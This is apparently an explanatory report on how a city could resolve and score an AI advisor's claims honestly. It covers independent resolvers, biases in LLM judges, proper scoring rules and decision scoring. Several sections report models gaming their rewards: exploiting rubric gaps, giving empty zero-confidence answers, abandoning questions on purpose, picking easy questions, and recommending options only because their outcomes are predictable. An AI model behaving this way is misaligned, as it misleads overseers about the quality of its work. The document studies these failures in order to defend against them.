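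These results are theorems, not findings from cities or companies. Della Penna suggests experiments that could test the theory but reports none. The theorems assume that scores are bounded and that advisors choose whatever report earns them the most. They don't cover advisors who collude, and they offer no protection if the reference process is wrong. They also describe the worst case. At a leakage of 0.06, the theorem no longer rules out a profit from dishonesty, but an advisor may still be honest. The theory also assumes that honesty starts with an advantage. A good scoring formula has to provide that advantage, which is harder when the advice changes which outcomes anyone can observe.

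### Who picks and pays the resolver

Field evidence on a closely related question comes from factories in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants had been required to have an outside auditor visit three times a year, measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The government set the emissions limits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

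The system had several safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

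The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more.

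Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the old system, whose auditors didn't know that readings could be repeated. The table gives the results for particulates, an air pollutant. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Particulate readings | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
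| Old system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors. The plants in the new system responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

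Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat readings. And random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Some false reporting continued under the package, since auditors in the new system still reported far too many readings just below the limit.

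In the city's case, neither the advisor's developer nor the officials who approved the signal project should choose or pay the resolver, because both want the project to look successful. When Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, it used software to make the assignments so that neither the auditors nor the regulator could choose. The city could keep a list of qualified resolvers and draw one at random for each claim. It could pay the same fee whatever the verdict, from a budget that the transport department doesn't control, and have a second resolver redo a random fifth of the cases without notice.

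The comparison is weaker for claims that call for judgement, such as whether a plan took proper account of cyclists. Pollution is a physical quantity, so a second reading soon after the first is a good check on it, but a second resolver of a judgement claim provides only another opinion.

### AI systems as resolvers

AI resolvers would make second opinions easier to get, but they bring biases of their own, including a tendency to favour answers from related models. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had 12 models judge 2,205 pairs of answers, written in seven languages, that people had already compared. To look for self-preference, they checked whether each judge favoured answers from its own model family more than people and unrelated models did. Nine of the 12 combinations of judge and related model that they could test showed self-preference. It was clearest in judgements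 of overall quality and of how natural the writing was.

Ten of the 12 judges also favoured longer answers more often than people did, and judges tended to favour whichever answer came first. The best judges in the study date from 2025, so these biases may be larger or smaller in current models.

Asking the judge for its reasons did little to help, because judges often gave reasons that fitted their own verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts. Having several judges vote also did little. The best single judge agreed with people on 68.8% of judgements, and a vote among the top five agreed with them on 68.2%. Voting cancels out mistakes that judges make independently, but not those they share.

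A city that needs a model as resolver should therefore choose one from a different developer than the advisor's. A fresh prompt to the advisor's own model doesn't provide an independent opinion. Removing the advisor's name may not be enough either. Della Penna cites evidence that models favour their own writing partly because they recognise it. It is safer to have someone rewrite every advisor's report as a plain list of claims of similar length, and to shuffle the order. The city can also test several models on cases that people have already decided carefully, then use the best one.

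### How an advisor can game an outside standard

Even if neutral experts write the standard and an unrelated model applies it, an advisor trained on the resulting scores can learn to score well without giving better advice.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this happens. They trained small language models to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a separate model graded the answers against it to set the reward. The models in training neither wrote the rubrics nor graded themselves. To check whether the rewards were deserved, the researchers had three stronger models, each from a different company, grade the answers with the same rubrics. They didn't use these grades in training.

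One checker was GPT-4o mini, a fairly weak model. The scores it gave rose sharply during training, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. In medicine, among the criteria that the checker had just begun to credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The checkers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Checkers gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it made a related claim instead of the required one. In the bus case, a checker might pass a report on the criterion "gives the effect on buses and pedestrians" even though the report covers only buses.

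A stronger checker could not make up for gaps in the rubric itself. Even when the model was trained with the stronger checker, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise, less relevant and lower in overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because most criteria rewarded an answer for including something. A longer answer with more claims can meet more of these criteria even if some claims are false.

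So the scores were unreliable both because the checker misapplied the rubric and because the rubric left out something important. A better resolver helps with the first problem, but only a better standard helps with the second. An advisor that writes its own rubric has even more opportunity to exploit such omissions.

Changing which criteria count can make a rubric harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first confirmed the problem by having both the judge that supplied the reward and a stronger judge grade a model at regular points during training. On difficult medical questions, the model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. They then repeated the training but left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They graded all answers to a question on the same criteria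 to keep the scores comparable.

Randomly leaving out criteria helped but did not solve the problem. Without random omissions, the stronger judge's score on science questions fell by 21.5 points from its peak. It fell by 18.0 points when the researchers left out 30% of the criteria and by 16.4 when they left out 50%. The benefit was smaller on medical questions, and for the smallest model, leaving out half the medical criteria made no difference. Leaving out similar criteria together worked better, because otherwise a near-duplicate of an omitted criterion could keep rewarding the same trick.

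Another approach is to look for flaws in the rubric before using it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. Under a rubric that checks only the name of the capital, this answer gets full marks. In the paper's method, one model looks for bad answers that pass the current rubric, a second confirms that they are bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch them. This process is repeated for up to seven rounds. A grader using rubrics that a model had written in one go picked the better of two answers 70.1% of the time, which rose to 77.1% after the rubrics were revised this way.

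If a city judges advice by the same rubric every month, developers can tailor their advisors to it. The city can use both methods to make this harder. Before adopting a rubric, it can ask a rival advisor to write useless advice that would pass, then fix the gaps this reveals. It can also register 12 criteria in advance, draw six by lot once all the advice is in, and apply those six to every advisor. The registered plan has to include the lottery, or an official could pick the six criteria that suit a favourite.

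The city should also occasionally show experts an advisor's old and new advice without the rubric and ask which is better. If the advisor's scores keep rising but the experts prefer the older advice, the city should replace the rubric.

### When the advisor knows more than the resolver

Having an outsider set the standard and decide the result assumes that the outsider can tell good advice from bad. A capable advisor may know more than the people who check it, and their standard can then penalise it for being right.

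There is good evidence that experts who set the standard can be wrong where the AI is right. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was eventually judged right on 49 of them, but at first it seemed to have made several more errors. When the researchers went back to the experts about these, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and the model's answer was correct in every case.

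Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They had physicists recheck six widely used sets of physics problems. In the three sets drawn from public sources, the physicists reviewed 152 cases in which graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol as wrong. Only four were the model's errors, and the other 148 came from faulty grading, wrong answer keys or badly worded questions. In one case the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had (√6/18)P, an equal quantity. After the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped one from a set of 50 condensed matter problems, the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

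Physics problems like these have definite answers, and experts had prepared many of the answer keys. A city's judgements about transport advice could easily contain more mistakes. If an advisor is usually right, a large share of its apparent failures may be the resolver's mistakes.

This is a strong argument for correcting resolvers, but a weak one for letting advisors resolve their own claims. In both studies, the model's answers were accepted because physicists had checked them. Advisors also misjudge their own work, as the coding agents did when they overrated their scores. The city needs a way for the advisor to report a possible error and for someone else to decide whether it is one.

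Corrections also have to go in both directions. Suppose 70 of an advisor's 100 claims come true, but the resolver gets 10% of cases wrong. It will mark seven true claims as failures and three false ones as successes, so the advisor's record shows 66 successes. If the city rechecks only the failures, it finds the seven mistakes and raises the total to 73. To get to 70, it has to recheck the successes too. For four of the six problem sets, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which the model had failed every attempt. This saved the experts' time, but it can't find wrong answers that a grader accepted.

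### An appeal that the advisor cannot decide

An appeal gives the advisor a new chance to influence its own label. Della Penna warns that a report with no limits on its form can make a model more likely to choose an action without making that action any better. Similarly, if the advisor can argue freely with the resolver, it may win appeals it should lose.

The city should therefore let the advisor submit evidence but not argue its case. The traffic office publishes its ruling before the advisor has said anything about the result. The advisor then has ten days to fill in a short form stating which record or rule it thinks the office got wrong, what evidence shows this, and the corrected figure. The rules in the April registration define what counts as evidence, such as a log, a published document or a calculation that someone else can repeat. They also limit appeals to three grounds: the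 data are wrong, the office misapplied a rule, or a rule has more than one reasonable meaning. An advisor that thinks the measure itself was a bad choice can say so before the next forecast.

The city should draw the reviewer at random from a list of people who have the right expertise and had no part in the first ruling. A clerk gives the reviewer only the alleged error and the evidence, without saying who filed the appeal. Suppose the office has ruled that the average delay in June was 5.3 minutes, so the forecast of 5.0 minutes or less failed. The advisor might appeal in any of these ways.

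| What the advisor submits | What the reviewer does |
| --- | --- |
| The office used the new June timetable instead of the one in force on 1 May | Reruns the program with the registered timetable, and reverses the ruling if the average is 5.0 minutes or less |
| The clocks on 30 buses were a minute fast | Asks the operator for its test records, and corrects the data if they confirm the fault |
| The rules do not say how to treat a bus that police diverted around an accident | Calculates the average both ways, and records no result if the two answers lead to different verdicts |
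| A street festival closed four junctions for a week | Rejects the appeal, because the claim covered every day of June |

Della Penna also suggests that the city could pay independent challengers for each error they find, whether it helped or hurt the advisor. Challengers would use the same form as advisors, and the reviewer would not know which of them had filed an appeal. Advisors would then not be the only ones looking for mistakes, and challengers would expose some of the claims that the office had wrongly counted as successes.

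Reducing an appeal to a form can leave out context that a good argument depends on, and Della Penna acknowledges that stripping out persuasive language can also remove useful detail. The form can allow a long technical attachment, such as a derivation, as long as the reviewer can check each step without having to trust the advisor.

The city can test how well the reviewer resists persuasion. It can ask a strong model to write convincing appeals about errors that don't exist, mix them in with real appeals, and count how many of the fake ones succeed. Suppose the reviewer grants six out of 100 fake appeals. An advisor that appealed every loss in similar cases would turn about 6% of those losses into successes, a leakage of about 0.06. That much leakage was enough in the earlier example to put the advantage of honesty in doubt, so the city would need stricter rules of evidence or a second reviewer.

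Some appeals will be too difficult for any reviewer the city can find. The city can then ask other experts, or models from other developers, to work out the answer without seeing the advisor's. Similarly, when Ansari and colleagues could not obtain the official solutions to one set of problems, they had physicists derive the answers independently. If several independent attempts agree with the advisor, the city has good reason to reverse the ruling. If the attempts disagree with each other, the city should record that the claim has no result, because accepting the advisor's answer would let the advisor decide its own appeal.

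## Scoring forecasts so that honesty pays

Once the resolver has decided whether a claim came true, the city needs a formula to score the advisor's probability against the outcome. Below, q is the probability the advisor stated, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Two formulas are common, and both are penalties, so a lower score is better.

- The Brier score is the squared gap, (q − y)².
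- The logarithmic score is −ln q if the claim came true and −ln(1 − q) if it did not. It depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.

An advisor that gave an 80% chance of 5.0 minutes or less gets a Brier score of 0.64 and a log score of 1.61 when the result is 5.3. If June had come out at 4.8, the scores would have been 0.04 and 0.22. The two formulas differ most when an advisor says 100% and is wrong. Its Brier score is then 1, the worst possible, but its log score is infinite, and no later success can lower its average log score.

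*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

### Why exaggeration costs the advisor

Suppose the advisor believes that a claim has probability p of coming true, but states q. It expects a penalty of (1 − q)² with probability p, and of q² with probability 1 − p. Multiplying out and regrouping gives its expected Brier score:

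p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The advisor's statement has no effect on p(1 − p). It affects only (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the advisor expects its best score when it states what it believes. (The derivation assumes that the statement doesn't change the chance of the event, which is often false when a city acts on a forecast.)

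Here are the expected penalties for an advisor that believes 70%. The last column uses absolute error, the plain gap between q and y.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

Absolute error rewards exaggeration, though it looks as reasonable as the Brier score. If an advisor believes an event has probability p and forecasts q, its expected error is p + (1 − 2p)q, which falls as q rises whenever p is above one half. An advisor trying to minimize that error would say 100% for anything it thought more likely than not and 0% for anything it thought less likely, so the city could no longer tell a 55% chance from a 95% one.

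A cruder formula gives one point for putting more than 50% on what happened. An advisor that believes 70% cannot expect a higher score by reporting another number, but it would score just as well by reporting 51% or 99%. Such a rule is proper but not strictly proper, because under a strictly proper rule, any misstatement lowers the expected score.

The Brier penalty for misstating a probability is the same whether the advisor lied or misjudged. If events to which it gives 80% happen 60% of the time, its average score is 0.04 worse than if it had said 60%. The penalty for a small exaggeration is also small. An advisor that believes 80% but says 90% expects its score to be only 0.01 worse. If saying 90% also makes the resolver 1.5 percentage points more likely to decide that the claim came true, the advisor can expect a better score by exaggerating.

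### The curve behind every proper rule

The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1971. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) gave a rigorous version of his result. The result is easiest to follow in terms of rewards, which are the penalties with a minus sign in front.

Under any proper rule, a graph of the reward an honest advisor expects against the advisor's belief, from 0 to 1, is a convex curve, one that bends upwards like a bowl. For a stated probability q, the straight line that touches the curve at q gives the rule's two possible rewards. Its height at the right-hand edge of the graph is the reward if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge is the reward if it doesn't.

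An advisor that believes p but states q expects the average of those two rewards weighted by p, which is the height of q's line at p. The bowl-shaped curve never dips below a line that touches it, so the highest line at p is the one that touches the curve there. The advisor gets that line by stating p. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other line is lower at p and the rule is strictly proper.

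For the Brier score, the curve is −p(1 − p). The line that touches it at 0.9 has height −0.01 at the right edge and −0.81 at the left, which are the Brier penalties for a stated 90% with the sign reversed. At a belief of 0.7, the line is at −0.25 and the curve is at −0.21, which are the two Brier figures in the table. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this picture perhaps the best way to think about proper scoring rules. It also works in reverse, since any bounded convex curve produces a proper rule.

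### Choosing among the proper rules

Somebody still has to pick the curve, and the choice determines which errors matter most. Suppose many cities receive the same forecast, and each acts if the stated probability exceeds its own threshold t. The threshold is 1% for a city deciding whether to inspect a bridge and 90% for one deciding whether to demolish it. A city that acts loses t if the event doesn't happen, and a city that doesn't act loses 1 − t if the event happens. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that practically every proper rule is a weighted total of losses like these. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50% but 101 at 1%, so it penalizes errors about rare events much more severely.

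With enough data, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities ranks first under any strictly proper rule. But all real advisors are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that these rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

Strictly proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters very differently in practice. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The Brier and log rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One person came third by Brier score but last by log score, because some of that person's extreme forecasts were wrong. Another rose from fourth to first. Ten people is a small sample, but a second comparison involved 624. The crowd's average forecast beat 519 of them under the Brier score,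 but only 333 under another strictly proper rule, which heavily penalises low probabilities for events that then happen. Someone who wanted to show that crowds are wise, or that they aren't, could have chosen a rule that supported that conclusion.

Merkle and Steyvers conclude that proper scoring rules constrain the forecaster much more than they constrain whoever chooses the rule. An advisor that could choose the scoring formula in July might therefore improve its rank even if every probability it had stated was honest. The city should name the formula in the April record, along with the measure and the verdict rule.

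The city should also tell the advisor how it will score the forecasts. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, reviewed 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, and judged that only ten had given participants enough information to work out what a good decision was. If participants have to guess how the researchers will score them, a poor score may only mean that they guessed wrong. An honest probability is the best report under every proper rule, though, so the city can collect forecasts under one proper rule and later score them under another as a check. It can't do that with forecasts collected under absolute error, because an advisor who believed 55% may have reported 100%.

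Merkle and Steyvers suggest choosing a rule by first deciding how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. In their data, once they set the false alarm's share of the combined harm between 20% and 80%, the remaining choices made little difference. A city that considers a missed tornado nine times as bad as a false alarm puts that share at 10%, outside that range, so it would be wise to compare several rules. For a question like June's bus delay, where neither error is a disaster, the Brier score is a sensible default.

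The log score suits questions on which the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, but people are often tempted to soften its infinite penalty, for example by treating any probability below 1% as if it were 1%. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, notes that a log score with such a floor is no longer exactly proper. With a floor of 1%, an advisor that believes 99% expects a penalty of 0.056 if it says 99%, but only 0.046 if it says 100%, because the floor makes the penalty for being wrong the same in both cases.

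### Paying for research

An advisor can be honest without doing any research. Suppose it would forecast a 50% chance of the bus delay without research, and a day's research would move its forecast to either 40% or 60%. Under the Brier score, the research improves its expected score from 0.25 to 0.24. If the research costs the developer more than that 0.01 improvement is worth, the city will get the 50% forecast, which is honest but made without research.

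In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) looked for the proper rule that rewards such effort the most when scores must stay between 0 and 1. When the forecaster starts at 50%, that rule is the crude formula that gives a point for being on the right side of 50%. The advisor expects 0.5 points without research and 0.6 with it, a gain ten times as large as under the Brier score. The crude formula still gives forecasts of 60% and 95% the same score, but adding a small amount of a strictly proper rule restores the incentive to be exact. If the advisor would have started at 80%, the dividing line should be at 80%, so the city needs some idea of the advisor's starting forecast. Li and colleagues also found that the Brier score is always within a constant factor of the best rule that doesn't use this knowledge, which makes it a reasonable choice for a city that lacks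 it.

### When the forecast is a single number

Many forecasts contain no probability. The advisor says "average delay will be 5.3 minutes", and the city measures how far off the forecast was. Whether 5.3 was an honest answer depends on how the city measures that error.

Say the advisor thinks June will probably bring a delay of 4.8 minutes, but sees a one-in-five chance that roadworks push it to 7.3.

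| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.8 minutes (the median) | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 5.3 minutes (the mean) | 0.8 | 1.00 |

Absolute error distorts probability forecasts, but it works well here if the city wants the median. Squared error elicits the mean. If the city asks for a "best prediction" and chooses between the two measures in July, it may punish an advisor for giving the median when it scores for the mean, or the reverse. The advisor can also claim afterwards that it meant whichever of the two looks better.

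Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, used 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile share price to show that some error measures rank a forecaster who gives the same number every day above one who knows how the prices are generated. A "statistician" knew the process and always forecast the true mean, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day and an "optimist" forecast 5. The pessimist beat the statistician on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and by a wide margin on percentage error. The optimist won on relative error, which divides the error by the forecast instead of the price. The statistician came first only on squared error. A fourth forecaster, who had the statistician's knowledge but was also told the scoring formula in advance, adjusted its forecasts to each formula and did at least as well as everyone else on absolute, squared and relative error.

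Gneiting recommends naming either the scoring function or the quantity to be forecast, such as the mean or the median, before anyone forecasts. If the city instead asks for the probability that delay will fall below each of several values, it can add up the Brier scores. Weather forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score, which extends this sum to every possible value.

### When only the best score wins

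Everything so far assumes that the advisor aims for a good score. If the city renews only the advisor with the best score, each advisor aims to beat the others instead.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and another believes 90%. If both report their beliefs, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which it believes has a 20% chance. If it reports 95% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which it believes has an 80% chance. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score, but the contest rewards only the best score.

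Forecasters in real contests sometimes submit something other than their best estimates to improve their chances. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. He broke no rule, but the organisers did not get his best estimate of each game.

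No contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula can avoid this completely, as Witkowski and colleagues prove. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many probabilities to report, so some misstatements must cost nothing. Their repair is a weighted lottery. Each forecast earns a reward R = 1 − (q − y)². With two forecasters, A and B, the chance that A wins is

1/2 + (R for A − R for B)/2

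A cannot influence B's reward, so it maximises its chance by maximising its own expected R, which it does by being honest. The table shows how A rates its chances if it believes the probability is 80% and expects B to say 90%.

| A says | Best score wins | Lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |

Forecasters now have a reason to be honest, but only a slight one, and luck largely decides who wins. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other truthful contest between two forecasters on one question is better at picking the more accurate one. When there are many questions, they hold a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win, provided the questions are independent. One spell of bad weather could decide forty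 claims about the same month's traffic, so the city would learn little more from them than from a few.

Witkowski and colleagues cite a model that supports tolerating some exaggeration. In it, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, because averaging pulls forecasts too far towards the middle. They argue that better ways of combining forecasts correct for this and can use honest reports. A city that relies on one advisor has no forecasts to average. A city that can afford to should pay every advisor according to that advisor's own score instead of holding a contest.

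### Training language models with proper scores

A developer can also use a scoring rule as the reward in training. Developers who train models to reason usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as an answer the model knew, and a confident error gets the same reward as an admission of ignorance. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence after each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they had removed some of those paragraphs. The table shows how the model did on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct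 answers, with answers grouped by confidence.

| Training reward | Correct, same kind | Calibration error | Correct, other datasets | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model lost almost no accuracy, and its stated confidence became far more informative. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy barely changed. Prompting was much less effective than rewarding calibration during training. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, so a city shouldn't assume that an advisor trained this way on trivia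 will be well calibrated about buses.

The reward needs both parts because the model chooses its own answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p). This penalty is zero when p is 0 or 1, and the model can easily make p zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero, which earned a perfect Brier score even though none of the answers were correct.

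Adding 1 for a correct answer changes the expected reward to p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. The log score doesn't have this property, because with the same bonus, any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a negative expected reward, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0. In a toy task where the model had to guess the next of five random symbols, training with the log score made it refuse to guess almost every time. This didn't happen on the factual questions, although the model did slightly worse on them with the log score than with the Brier score.

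A reward can favor deliberate errors without the model learning to exploit it. But in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes do learn to exploit it on practical datasets, by giving up on selected questions. They worked out which rewards are safe. For example, the Brier penalty must not count for more than the bonus for correctness. If it counts double, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever the chance p of being correct is below one half, and the model again does better by answering wrongly on purpose. The safe rewards were resistant to this in their experiments. More recently, *RL-ARC* (2026) also used the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extended the approach from one answer to a distribution over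 several.

Forecasting real events is closer to an advisor's job. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the Brier scores of its forecasts. One version of the reward gave a missing forecast a penalty of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%, so an honest model could never expect to gain by giving no forecast. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement from this kind of training at 5–10% of the Brier score, but warns that after enough training the forecasts can drift towards 0% and 100%. One likely reason is that a model that sees the same questions repeatedly can memorise the outcomes, and then a forecast of 0% or 100% gets the best score.

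*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids that problem by training on questions whose answers do not exist yet, and its model's forecasts improved over successive days of training. Chance is still a problem. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. If an unlikely event happens, training reinforces whatever reasoning led to a high forecast, including bad reasoning.

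### Honest answers to easy questions

The model that learned to give empty answers reported its confidence accurately, because it could not misjudge whether a worthless answer was correct. An advisor that chooses its own questions can likewise score well by choosing easy ones. A bonus for correct answers doesn't prevent this, because the advisor can earn it on easy questions.

The reason is the term p(1 − p), which remains in the expected score even when the advisor is honest. A truthful advisor expects a Brier score of 0.0475 on a question where it believes 95%, and 0.25 where it believes 50%. So if one advisor forecasts only that large institutions will miss their announced deadlines, and another takes on the bus delay, the first can expect a score about five times better with no more skill or honesty. Even if it carelessly says 80% about events it believes are 95% likely, it expects 0.07,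 still much better than the 0.25 an honest advisor expects on a 50% question.

Changing the formula does not solve this, because the curve behind a strictly proper rule has no straight stretches. It therefore cannot be flat, and an honest advisor's expected score has to depend on the question. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that average scores are hard to compare when other forecasters may have picked easier questions. In tests by Damani and colleagues, the model trained only on correctness gave confidence levels of 85% to 100% for everything. It looked well calibrated on one dataset because the questions were so easy that every model got about 90% of them right. A city that wants to compare advisors should therefore give them all the same questions or correct their scores for difficulty.

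## Scoring recommendations that change the outcome

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect what happens. A weather forecast doesn't change the chance of rain, but delay at the 40 junctions depends on whether the city takes the advice. The city also sees only the result of the option it chooses.

An advisor scored on accuracy therefore has a reason to recommend the option whose outcome is easiest to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this in *Decision Scoring Rules* with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. The score is twice the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. In a version of their example about buses, re-timing the signals has an even chance of cutting delay to 5.0 minutes, and leaving them alone has no chance.

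| Recommendation | Honest forecast of success | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-time the signals | 50% | 2 × 0.5 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 |
| Leave them alone | 0% | 2 × 1 − (1² + 0²) = 1 |

The advisor doubles its expected score by recommending the option that is certain to fail, and its forecast for that option is perfectly accurate. If the better option had ten equally likely results instead of two, the advisor's expected score for recommending it would be only 0.1.

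The city could ask for a forecast of each option and make the choice itself, but the advisor could then lie about the option it wants the city to reject. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). One option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the first option and an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If the advisor says 20% for the first option, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. Nobody can catch the lie, because only the second option is tried and its forecast was honest. Similarly, a forecaster who finds jams on one road hard to predict could forecast a terrible jam there, so that drivers take a more predictable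 road.

An independent resolver doesn't solve this. Settlement factorization keeps an advisor's report out of the label that scores it, but as Della Penna acknowledges, the report still affects which action the city takes and so which result it can observe. The advisor doesn't need to scheme for this to be a problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition among the pressures that could produce such behaviour. If the city renewed the advisor with the best record, it would favour recommendations with predictable results, just as it would favour easy standards.

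More forecasters don't necessarily help either. In a decision market, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders forecast the result of each possible action, the principal takes the action with the best forecast, and trades about the other actions are void. Each trader earns a reward for improving on the previous forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind, but the last trader believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader says so, the company picks wind, and the trader earns nothing because they didn't change the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for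 correcting the solar forecast.

### Paying the advisor in shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for payment formulas that lead an advisor to recommend the best action and forecast its result honestly. They proved that, apart from extreme cases, such a formula can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and what its expected value is to the principal. It cannot also reward the advisor for accurately forecasting the spread of possible results or the chance of a particular result.

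Suppose one plan is sure to be worth 6 and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 12. Both are worth 6 on average. If an honest advisor earned more for the sure plan, it would also earn more for a sure plan worth slightly less than 6, and would recommend that plan even though the gamble is worth more on average. The expected payment must therefore be the same for all plans with the same average. The curve behind the formula is then flat across the forecasts for these plans, so the payment can't penalise an advisor for misstating one as another.

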